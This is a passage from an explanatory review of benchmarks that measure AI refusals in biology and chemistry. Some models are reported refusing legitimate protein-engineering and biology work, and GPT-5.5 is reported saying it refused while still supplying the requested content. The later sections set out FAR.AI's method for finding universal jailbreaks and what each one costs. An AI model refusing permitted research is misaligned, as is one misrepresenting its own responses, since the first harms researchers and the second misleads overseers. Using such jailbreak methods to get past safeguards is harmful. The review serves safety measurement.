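| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.298 | 0.421 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 |
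| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.004 | 0.009 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from eighth place among the 19 models to second. It answers or partly answers most dual-use prompts but refuses almost all the plainly harmful ones. Answering the dual-use prompts is a failure only if the model should have refused them, and all of them have a legitimate research purpose. For example, someone who designs a protein to bind a toxin may be working on an antidote. The dual-use J therefore counts some refusals of legitimate work as successes. The other version avoids this problem but uses only 15 prompts.

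GPT-5.4 Mini instead falls from fifth to sixteenth, which may be partly due to the scoring. The researchers used judge models to score responses to the main prompts, but for the 15 harmful prompts they used a program that looks for refusal phrases. In a check on 150 responses, the program missed four hedged refusals that the judges had caught. GPT-5.4 Mini refuses indirectly more often than any other model in the test, so the program may have missed more of its refusals.

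Grok 4.20's first place on the dual-use J is also uncertain, because each rate comes from 47 prompts and five attempts at the same prompt tend to turn out alike. If each prompt counts as one observation, the 95% interval for Grok 4.20's lead of 0.11 over Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs from about −0.07 to 0.29. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 are too far behind for this uncertainty to put Grok 4.20's lead over them in doubt.

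J is most useful for following one developer over time. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of the benign prompts, and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. All three refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals of benign prompts only lowered J, from 0.67 to 0.23. Going by the majority of five attempts at each prompt, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, 21 of them about benign targets, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Claude Opus 4.8, tested on 29 May 2026, refused 57% of benign prompts, according to the results page. RefusalBench includes no jailbreaks, so it can't show whether the stricter settings made the models harder to trick.

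### Country, developer and access path

The spread between models might reflect differences in national rules or attitudes. To test this, Weidener and colleagues compared how often American and Asian models refused benign prompts, since danger can't explain those refusals. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which pairs every model in one group with every model in the other and counts the pairs in which the first group's model has the higher refusal rate. Ten American and six Asian models make 60 pairs, so the count should be near 30 if the groups don't differ. They report a count of 33 and a p-value of 0.393, which is no evidence of a difference. The refusal rates in their table give a count of 38 and a p-value of about 0.21, perhaps because the test used a different definition of refusal, but the conclusion is the same.

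The test included too few models to detect a moderate effect. Europe had only one model, Mistral Large 3, so it could not be tested. Models also vary greatly within each region. Asia, for example, includes both Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which refused 0.6% of all prompts.

The developer mattered much more. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a refusal while the others stay fixed. After allowing for the type of task and the risk tier, they found that the odds were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. This does not mean 21 times as many refusals, because odds are refusals divided by non-refusals. On benign prompts, Anthropic's models refused 43.8% and the others 12.9%, which gives

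(0.438 ÷ 0.562) ÷ (0.129 ÷ 0.871) ≈ 5

On borderline prompts, the rates were 93.1% and 16.5%, an odds ratio of about 68. The single figure of 21 does not show this difference between tiers.

The estimate's 95% interval depends on which observations are treated as independent. If the researchers allow for similarity among responses to the same prompt, the interval is 14.6–30.3. But all of one model's responses also share the same safeguards, and only four of the 18 models in this analysis came from Anthropic. Allowing for that widens the interval to 5.7–77.6. The wider interval is the right one for a claim about developers, and even its lower end is a large effect. However, three of the four Anthropic models are successive versions of Opus, so the four are not separate tests of Anthropic's policy.

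Weidener and colleagues attribute the effect to Anthropic's access path rather than to the model alone. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals share one reason code, partly because the researchers automatically assigned it to any response that came back marked as filtered. Some responses to prompts that were not plainly harmful also came back with this mark. In the follow-up test with different system prompts, so did most of the refusals from Anthropic's two models.

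In that follow-up, both Anthropic models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt whatever the system prompt said, which is further evidence that a filter outside the model made the decision. Responses to benign prompts varied more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 62% of them, up from 42%, when the system prompt described the user as a qualified researcher doing approved work. Either the filter also processes the system prompt or the model makes some of the decisions itself.

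If there is a filter, it does more than match pathogen names. Among tasks on harmless human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of those about predicting a protein's structure, 84% of those about designing enzymes and all of those about making a protein more stable. They tended to refuse more often the closer a task came to producing something usable. Either a classifier or the model's own training could produce this pattern. Sending identical prompts to the same Anthropic model through routes with different filters would help distinguish these explanations, but RefusalBench does not include that comparison.

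### Partial answers

A yes-or-no count of refusals does not distinguish a full protocol from a vague, heavily qualified answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both refused few dual-use prompts (17.0% and 3.0%), but Flash Lite answered 93.2% in full, while Pro answered 16.2% in full and 64.3% in part. DeepSeek R1 never refused a dual-use prompt but gave partial answers to 36.2%.

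Nine of the 18 models that Weidener and colleagues class as frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least a tenth. About a third of their partial answers mentioned safety or misuse. The researchers did not grade what the partial answers contained, so some may have been complete instructions with a disclaimer and others harmless background. The question-by-question scoring in FORTRESS would separate these cases because it gives points for harmful content whatever the tone of the answer.

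The paper defines a strict refusal in three ways, which changes even the count of plain refusals for some models. Its main tables count direct and indirect refusals, and show DeepSeek R1 refusing 0.4% of benign prompts. The supplement gives 11.9%, apparently because it also counts responses with no usable content.

RefusalBench covers only protein design, so it can't show how a model handles chemical, radiological or nuclear requests, or most other biology. All five authors work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence and say they have met over-refusal in their own work, which gives them a practical reason to care about it. But they also published their main prompts and analysis code for others to check.

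### Hazards hidden in routine work

The prompts in RefusalBench name their targets, so a filter with a list of dangerous organisms and toxins could earn a high dual-use J. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, describes BioSecBench-Refusal, a test that such a filter would fail. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks that look like ordinary research but conceal a hazard. LatchBio gave the tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out work in several steps. It tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it.

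Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards, so its Youden's J would be negative. The two refusal rates were also strongly correlated (0.91). LatchBio concludes that safeguards react to a task's wording rather than its biology. The choice of tasks made this result likely, because the specialists kept obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, while many routine tasks contained them. The test shows that wording can mislead the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen with real requests.

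As in RefusalBench, many refusals came from outside the model. A filter in OpenAI's API blocked 40% of the routine tasks for GPT-5.5, and the model refused only another 4%. LatchBio also asked the agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then flagged between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. With 46 such tasks, even the largest increase is only about three more tasks flagged, so this is weak evidence that reasoning about a request helps.

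The over-refusal rates in these tests differ mainly because each test counts different kinds of prompts as harmless. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.5% of FORTRESS's harmless prompts, many of which ask for history or general education. Later Opus models refused between a third and three-quarters of RefusalBench's benign prompts, which ask for detailed help with protein engineering. BioTIER's broader set of harmless biology questions gives much lower rates. A model that almost never refuses a student by mistake may still refuse a protein engineer too often to be usable, and its developer risks losing the engineer as a customer.

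## The same safeguards tested again and again

A developer can loosen a filter within a day after customers complain, or tighten it just as quickly after reading an alarming study. The model's name stays the same, so a single test can't detect the change. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that only one of four leading models behaved as it had before when SecureBio's researchers repeated the same prompts several weeks later.

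### Where BioTIER draws its lines

BioTIER has 542 prompts in three sets. The Catastrophe Avoidance set has 249 prompts that SecureBio wants models to refuse no matter who asks. The Biomedical Dual Use Research of Concern set has 149 that models should answer for verified researchers but not for the general public. The Related Biology set has 144 that models should always answer. The 398 high-risk prompts mentioned in earlier comparisons are the first two sets combined.

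The researchers worked with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and other biosecurity specialists to divide biology into 53 themes, and assigned each theme to one of three sets. Catastrophe Avoidance has 17 themes, such as weaponisation and large-scale production of pathogens. The dual-use set has 12, mostly laboratory work with dangerous organisms and toxins. Related Biology has 24, from immunology to the history of weapons programmes. The specialists then wrote prompts for each theme and kept only those that passed three rounds of review by consensus.

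The user's purpose therefore doesn't affect the correct answer. A vaccine researcher who asks about a Catastrophe Avoidance topic should get the same refusal as anyone else. The researchers acknowledge that experts must judge subjectively where a risk becomes too high, and another panel might have classified some themes differently.

The test is also designed to be hard to pass by matching words. The prompts range from single sentences to long research scenarios, and some deliberately avoid naming any organism. Only 174 of the 398 high-risk prompts concern an organism or toxin on official lists of dangerous agents. Ten of the 24 harmless themes, including pathogen evolution and epidemiology, lie close to the boundary with high-risk topics. However, the harmless prompts tend to be shorter and more conceptual than the high-risk ones, so a model could get part of its score by reacting to long,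 practical questions, whatever their subject.

### How a response becomes a refusal

The researchers sent each prompt to each model ten times, for a total of 5,420 responses per model. They used the highest reasoning setting available, gave the models no tools and did not continue the conversation after the first answer.

Three small models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) voted on whether each response contained the specific thing the user had asked for, unless the API's code already showed that the exchange was blocked. Partial help counted as an answer, even if it came with warnings. All three judges agreed on about 96% of the responses they graded.

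Judging the substance of a response matters because models sometimes refuse a request and help with it in the same response. SecureBio observed this in April 2026, when OpenAI gave it early versions of GPT-5.5 to test. On one protein-design task, the model said it was refusing in every run but still earned points for correct content, often by researching an "alternative" that met many of the original aims.

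BioTIER's procedure is less convincing for empty responses, because it could mistake a technical fault for a refusal. When a response was empty, the judges read the model's reasoning if the researchers could recover it. If there was no reasoning either, the response counted as a refusal.

### A gap of more than ninety points

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the high-risk prompts and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. Eight Claude models refused more than 90%, including Claude Opus 4, which had the lowest attack success rates in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Among other developers' models, xAI's Grok 4.20 refused the most, at 80.2% in May. The three Mistral models refused between 9.1% and 10.2%. These tests came a year after those of Kumar and colleagues and used different prompts and judges, but Anthropic and Mistral were still near opposite ends of the range.

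Company policy alone doesn't explain the scores. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day, but gave the extra CBRN protections to Opus 4 and not to Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1% of the high-risk prompts, and the researchers attribute the gaps within the Claude family to those protections. This comparison is more informative than most because the two models share a developer and a generation.

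Newer generations usually refused more requests. Google's models refused roughly 9–12% in the Gemini 2.5 series and 45–54% in the first tests of the 3 series, while OpenAI's rose from 11–26% in the GPT-4 series to 47–73% in the GPT-5 series. Smaller models often refused less, but GPT-5 nano refused 59.6% and the larger GPT-5 mini 46.9%. Among open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1%.

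Models differ more in how often they refuse than in which kinds of questions they refuse. A strict model usually refuses nearly everything a lenient one does, plus a good deal more. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a large table. A model's general tendency to refuse accounted for 61% of the variation. A second pattern, accounting for another 10%, was partly related to whether a question was practical or conceptual. Anthropic's models were more inclined than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

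A model with a high average score can still fail often on a single theme. On one Catastrophe Avoidance theme, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons, 36 of the 52 models answered all twelve prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but answered six. The theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the failures of each of the four highest-scoring models. Developers may have overlooked the topic, or may consider it less dangerous than SecureBio does.

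The differences between models also limit what any single developer can achieve, because someone willing to try several models needs only one that answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts, counting a prompt as answered if the model refused it no more than six times in ten. Adding five more models raised the total to 388, and all 52 models refused the remaining ten. However, the most permissive models are mostly older, smaller or open-weight, and their answers may be worse.

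A model's refusal rate can differ widely between tests. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of the protein-design prompts from Weidener and colleagues in May 2026, but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts on 8 June. Perhaps the model is unusually likely to refuse protein-design requests, or the two teams used it through services with different filters.

### Whether stronger refusals make a model less useful

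Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3% (which SecureBio rounds to 75%), and also refused the most high-risk prompts. The table shows Youden's J in points, or a range where the researchers give only a range for a group of models.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
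| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 72.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | 94.9% | 86.3–89.4% | 81.2–84.3 |
| Grok 4.20, May | 80.2% | 95.3–97.8% | 75.5–78.0 |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | about 98–100% | 71–73 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 47.1% | about 98–100% | 45–47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | about 98–100% | 4–6 |

SecureBio argues that a developer can strengthen refusals without giving up much usefulness. One reason it gives is that the strictest models made most of their mistakes on questions close to the boundary, so a clearer definition of dangerous content should remove many of them. The paper's breakdown by theme largely supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts near the boundary (38%) and ten of the other 84 (12%), counting only prompts it refused in at least seven of ten attempts. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 35% and 8%.

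But 12% is a high refusal rate for ordinary biology. The refused prompts include three of the six on protein engineering, where Weidener and colleagues also found heavy over-refusal. A student who can't get an explanation of how pathogens evolve loses something, even if the question is near a boundary, and SecureBio itself put those questions in the set that models should always answer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by 28 points between May and July, while its score on the harmless prompts moved by no more than about two. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 1.5 points fewer of the high-risk prompts than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but answered at least ten points more of the harmless ones. The most cautious setting evidently doesn't give the best balance between refusing high-risk prompts and answering harmless ones.

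Neither case shows that a model can gain the last few points without refusing more harmless prompts. Gemini reached 73.5%, and several OpenAI models were already answering nearly all the harmless prompts at that level. Every model above 90% refused more than a tenth of them. All of those models come from Anthropic, so the extra refusals may be due to Anthropic's particular filters or to the difficulty of the task. BioTIER results can't distinguish between these explanations until another developer reaches the same level.

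The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows the tension more directly by reporting changes during training. Reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good responses) raised a safety-trained version of Beam's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and cut its answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. The next stage, which merged this version with a more capable one, reversed much of both changes, lowering refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raising answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. These are relative changes on the company's own broader safety test. If each is measured from the stage before, the two stages together raised refusals of harmful requests by about 3.5% and reduced answers to harmless ones by about 1.6%, a much smaller drop than after reinforcement learning alone.

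Model size also mattered. When the company increased it from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and method, over-refusal on an early version of the test fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A larger model may be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though this was one comparison by the developer.

### Four models tested twice

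The researchers ran BioTIER again on 2 July 2026 on one leading closed model from each of four developers.

| Model | High-risk prompts refused, first run | 2 July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% (11 May) | 73.5% | +28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% (28 May) | 95.0% | +0.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% (12 May) | 68.0% | −12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% (11 May) | 52.3% | −14.9 |

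In May, Grok 4.20 was almost 35 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. By July it was 5.5 points behind.

SecureBio describes Gemini's change as an increase of "almost 30%", but that figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, Gemini refused about 62% more prompts than before (28.0 ÷ 45.5). SecureBio's summary also names GPT-5.5 Pro as the OpenAI model that declined, but the paper's table of test dates lists a second run only for GPT-5.5 and a single run for GPT-5.5 Pro, on 12 May. The summary's "3 months" covers all the time spent testing models and writing the paper. The two runs on any one model were five to seven weeks apart.

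Language models vary from one attempt to the next, so some difference between runs is inevitable. Since both runs used the same 398 prompts, a lucky choice of prompts can't explain a change. What remains is the variation among the ten attempts at each prompt, and its largest possible size is easy to calculate. A yes-or-no result varies most when both outcomes are equally likely, which gives it a variance of 0.25. For 3,980 independent attempts,

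standard error of one run ≤ √(0.25 ÷ 3,980) ≈ 0.8 points

standard error of the change ≤ √2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.1 points

With 95% confidence, chance alone would therefore move a score by at most about 2.2 points. The changes in Gemini, Grok and GPT-5.5 are between five and thirteen times as large, while the change in Claude Opus 4.8 is well within that limit. The researchers also found that each model's scores moved mostly in one direction across many themes, whereas chance would have raised scores on some themes and lowered them on others.

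A change in the judges could in principle produce the same pattern, because the judges were commercial models, whose services can also change. For Gemini, this can't be the main cause, because the API codes show that almost all of its July refusals came from a filter and needed no judge. The harmless scores of all four models stayed within about two points, which suggests that the judges had not become generally stricter or more lenient. Repeating the run on a downloaded open-weight model, whose parameters stay fixed, would have been a useful check.

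The reason for GPT-5.5's fall is less clear. OpenAI may have narrowed a filter, changed the model without renaming it, or both. An earlier test shows why it is hard to tell which from a score alone. When SecureBio evaluated early versions of GPT-5.5 in April, OpenAI had switched off the API's biological filters. The model refused fewer of BioTIER's high-risk prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4's score included its filters, so SecureBio drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave once released.

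Whatever OpenAI and xAI changed brought no measurable gain on the harmless prompts in return, possibly because their models were already answering nearly all of them. Scientists doing dual-use work might have noticed a benefit that these prompts can't measure.

Two runs show that the safeguards differed on two dates, but not that scores change "from one day to the next", as SecureBio concludes. The change could have come in one step or several. The first runs took place between 6 April and 24 June, so the ranking of 52 models combines results from different times. Much of the middle of the ranking could look different a few weeks later, although nothing in the four repeat runs suggests that a gap of ninety points would close.

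In another case of a model changing under the same name, LatchBio found in a biology test that the version of xAI's Grok 4.6 then being served did significantly better than versions it had tested earlier. It scored highest of all the models LatchBio had tested on a combined measure of refusing disguised hazards and completing routine research. LatchBio attributes this mainly to the model's own reasoning, whereas Gemini's change came from a filter, so an outside observer can't assume that sudden improvements have the same cause.

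SecureBio has put BioTIER's results on a public refusal tracker and promises regular updates. It also includes them in a wider dashboard of biology tests, where it says every model goes through the same standardised process. The tracker will be most useful if SecureBio retests old models as well as adding new ones.

### When developers run the test themselves

Reflection, the company that makes Beam, has adopted BioTIER for its safety tests. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection compared Beam with twelve other open-weight models, sent each prompt three times instead of ten, and replaced the three judges with Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-oss 120B. Scores from Reflection's version and SecureBio's aren't directly comparable, because one judge may classify a response as vague help and another may classify it as a refusal.

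Wider use also creates a risk that a developer will train a model to refuse BioTIER's prompts in particular, since SecureBio gives developers access to them on request. The researchers withheld some prompts so they can check for this in future. Several AI companies helped pay for BioTIER's development, though the researchers say no funder influenced the prompts or the analysis.

### Monitoring fifteen developers, and chemistry as well

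BioTIER covers only biology. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, runs a broader monitoring platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covers biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, but has no separate category for radiological or nuclear weapons.

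Concordia AI runs existing tests on all the models and gives each model a capability score and a safety score, along with an index of overall risk in each area. Three of the tests measure whether models refuse harmful biology or chemistry questions.

| Test | Models that refused over 80% | Models with low refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval, biology | 40% | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| SOSBench, biology | 15% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
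| SOSBench, chemistry | 30% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |

The spread that SecureBio found in 2026 had already appeared in 2025 on other prompts, and it extends to chemistry. The two biology tests gave different results for how common strong safeguards are, so whether "most models refuse" depends heavily on which questions the testers chose. On SOSBench, twice as many models passed the 80% mark in chemistry as in biology, but in the study by Kumar and colleagues, chemical requests drew more unsafe answers than biological ones. Neither study matched its chemistry and biology questions for danger, which alone may explain the contradiction.

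Concordia AI also reports that the highest risk index reached by any model rose 38% in biology and 17% in chemistry over the previous year. This measure is a running record that can never fall, so it is a poor guide to the typical model. GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, while DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models became riskier and then improved in both biology and chemistry.

Greater capability probably explains part of the increase. Models that reason before answering scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety, and refusals of harmful chemistry questions barely improved over the year. A developer can therefore release a riskier model even if the refusal rate stays the same, because the model gives better answers when it doesn't refuse.

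This monitoring complements BioTIER's repeat runs by following successive models from each developer rather than one model over time. Better training may explain a new release's better score, but if an old release's score improves, that shows someone has changed the service or the model behind its name.

Concordia AI's report also includes StrongReject, which tests models against 31 jailbreaks, or methods of getting round refusals. About 40% of the models scored above 80 on a scale where higher means safer, and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout. BioTIER doesn't yet include jailbreaks, but SecureBio plans to add them, along with prompts in other languages and on chemical, radiological and nuclear topics. Until then, its 95% result for Claude Opus 4.8 applies only to open requests in English, with no further attempts after the first reply. In its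 April test of GPT-5.5, SecureBio made no concerted attempt at jailbreaking but still found that an innocent-sounding framing could sometimes weaken a refusal.

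## Measuring robustness by what it costs to break a safeguard

A person who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again, and each attempt through an API costs a little money. One measure of a model's safeguards is therefore how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated this cost for the flagship models of four companies at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the tests and launched the leaderboard in July 2026. There is strong evidence that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist these attacks far better than the other two models, but the dollar figures are less certain. For biological weapons, the test found no difference between the four.

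### What counted as a universal jailbreak

The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests state no bad purpose but are harmful because of their technical content. A jailbroken DeepSeek model drafted this half, and two specialists rated each request. The specialists agreed less often on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures may have legitimate uses. The other half make the harmful aim obvious, and no specialists reviewed them.

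Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly all of the 360 requests. The researchers sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if even one response gave harmful help. Grok 4.5 answered 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Testing only without jailbreaks would have made the four models seem almost equally safe.

Timm and colleagues then built attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 from techniques that tend to work. None of the attacks adapted to a model's answers.

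An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one domain, or 54 of 72. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from that domain if it worked on fewer than four. They repeated this with 24 requests before using all 72. An attack that works on three-quarters of requests would fail the first round only about 3% of the time, so this screening should have missed few universal jailbreaks.

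GPT-5.4 mini judged the responses. It counted a response as a jailbreak only if the response gave substantial help, addressed the original request, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist for that request. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 responses by hand and rechecked every case where their label differed from the model's. The model wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones, so the published counts of jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high.

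### From the price of a request to the cost of a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 come from a simple division:

average cost = money spent on random attacks ÷ universal jailbreaks found

The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies that FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Most of the difference in price per jailbreak therefore reflects how often the attacks worked.

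This average doesn't account for the fact that an attacker needs only one jailbreak, or that ten variations on one trick are harder to find by chance than ten unrelated tricks. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated how much a cost-conscious attacker should expect to spend to find a first jailbreak.

Their calculation starts with the price of one request, which depends on the developer's rates and the length of the prompt and the answer. The attacker tries an attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. If it passes, the attacker continues to 103 requests to confirm that it clears the 75% bar. With that many, an attack that works on exactly 75% of requests would pass the researchers' statistical test at most 5% of the time, while one that works on 85% would pass about 80% of the time. If *s* is the share of attacks that survive the first eight requests, then on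 average

requests per attack = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

If one attack in *N* is universal, the attacker will try about *N* attacks before finding one, so

expected cost = price per request × requests per attack × N × duplication factor

The duplication factor is 1 if the successful attacks have nothing in common and rises as they become more alike.

Suppose that each request costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks survive the first check and one in 50 of all attacks is universal. An average attack then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests and costs about 88 cents, so the attacker should expect to spend about $44 to find a universal one. A duplication factor of 2 would raise this to $88.

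### What zero successes can show

No attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol reached the 75% bar, so *N* is unknown for these models. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three still gives a limit. If a share *p* of all possible attacks worked, the chance that *n* random ones would all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,500 attacks, the largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing no success is given by

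(1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,500 = 0.2%

With 95% confidence, at most one attack in 500 works, so an attacker would have to try at least 500 on average. If 500 attacks cost $14,200, each would cost about $28, or 28 cents for each of its 103 requests. The true cost of finding an attack that works could be far higher, and if none does, no amount of money would be enough.

The rule assumes that the attacks are a random sample, but the red-teamer chose 500 of them deliberately. Applying it separately to each set gives limits of 0.3% for random attacks and 0.6% for attacks that this red-teamer might build.

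| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-built attacks | Total | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 (below 0.3%) | 0 (below 0.6%) | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 (below 0.3%) | 0 (below 0.6%) | 0 | over $14,200 |

These percentages allow a comparison without prices. Among random attacks, universal jailbreaks were at least 21 times as common for Grok 4.5, and at least six times as common for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Among expert-built attacks, they were at least 128 times as common for Grok 4.5 and at least 77 times as common for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

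In dollars, the ratios are about 245 for Grok ($14,200 ÷ $58) and 51 for Gemini ($14,200 ÷ $278). The title of FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), therefore fits Grok but not Gemini. Both ratios mix two measures, because $58 and $278 are simple averages and $14,200 comes from the longer formula. By the longer formula, the median cost across the five domains is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, which reduces the ratios to about 87 and 36.

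Even these figures may be too high. An attacker who gives up on most attacks after eight requests should spend much less than one who always sends 103, yet Timm and colleagues give the same minimum of $14,200 for both. If almost no attack on Claude Fable 5 survived the first check, their formula would put the minimum for the attacker who gives up early at about 8/103 of that figure, or $1,100, which is only seven times the median for Grok. They also give the same minimum for every model, although developers charge different prices. Prices are also a problem for any measure in dollars, since a company can make its model more expensive to break by charging more per request.

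The researchers varied many of their assumptions, such as the 75% bar and the number of requests in the first check. This changed the dollar amounts considerably but never the order of the models.

### CBRN weapons and cyberattacks

The longer formula gives these costs for each domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
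| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | no universal jailbreak | no universal jailbreak |

FAR.AI's lowest published price is $24, a simple average for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Under the longer formula, cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four domains in which any attack succeeded, perhaps because many of the successful attacks were variations on a few ideas. The lowest CBRN figure is $102, for chemical weapons with Grok. An attacker who skipped the eight-request check would pay $719 for the same result with Grok and $3,300 with Gemini.

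The totals of 448 and 249 include any attack that was universal in at least one domain, even if that domain was explosives or cyberattacks, so they are not specific to CBRN either.

FAR.AI's announcement also says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. This contradicts the paper, in which none of the 1,500 attacks was universal for biology on any of the four models. Most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one domain. A few attacks worked in as many as four, according to the notes for *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave.

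Filters probably account for much of the difference between biological requests and the others. When the researchers sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's API blocked 97–100% of the biological ones before Gemini began to answer, but at most 3% of the chemical ones and none of the radiological or nuclear ones. Grok's API blocked 81–83% of biological requests, 39% of chemical ones and 3–8% of radiological and nuclear ones. FAR.AI tested Gemini in the same week that SecureBio found Gemini's new filter operating.

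The biology result is less certain than the others because the judge missed 20 of the 60 harmful biology responses in the hand-labelled sample. If it missed a third of them throughout, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the bar. The judge can't always have been that inaccurate, since ten expert-built attacks reached the bar for biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version. Still, FAR.AI may have overlooked some biological jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok 4.5.

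Gleave gives two reasons why biology is better protected. Developers worked on it first, and a safeguard needs roughly a year of refinement before use. Dangerous information is also easier to separate from harmless information in biology than in chemistry. International conventions already name the chemical warfare agents, so the sensitive information is how to manufacture them, and much of that knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

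### Attackers who adapt

A determined attacker would read each refusal, change the prompt and try again. FAR.AI left such methods out of the first edition because running them for every attack and request would have cost too much. The $14,200 is therefore a minimum for one kind of search, and another kind may be cheaper.

FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either. Yet experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had earlier needed only six hours to develop one for cyberattacks. At a hypothetical $500 an hour, their time would have cost $3,000. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said the final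 version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks it had confirmed, but that AISI was unable to check this. FAR.AI and AISI may therefore have tested different versions of the safeguards. AISI later found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 too, according to Callahan's *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*.

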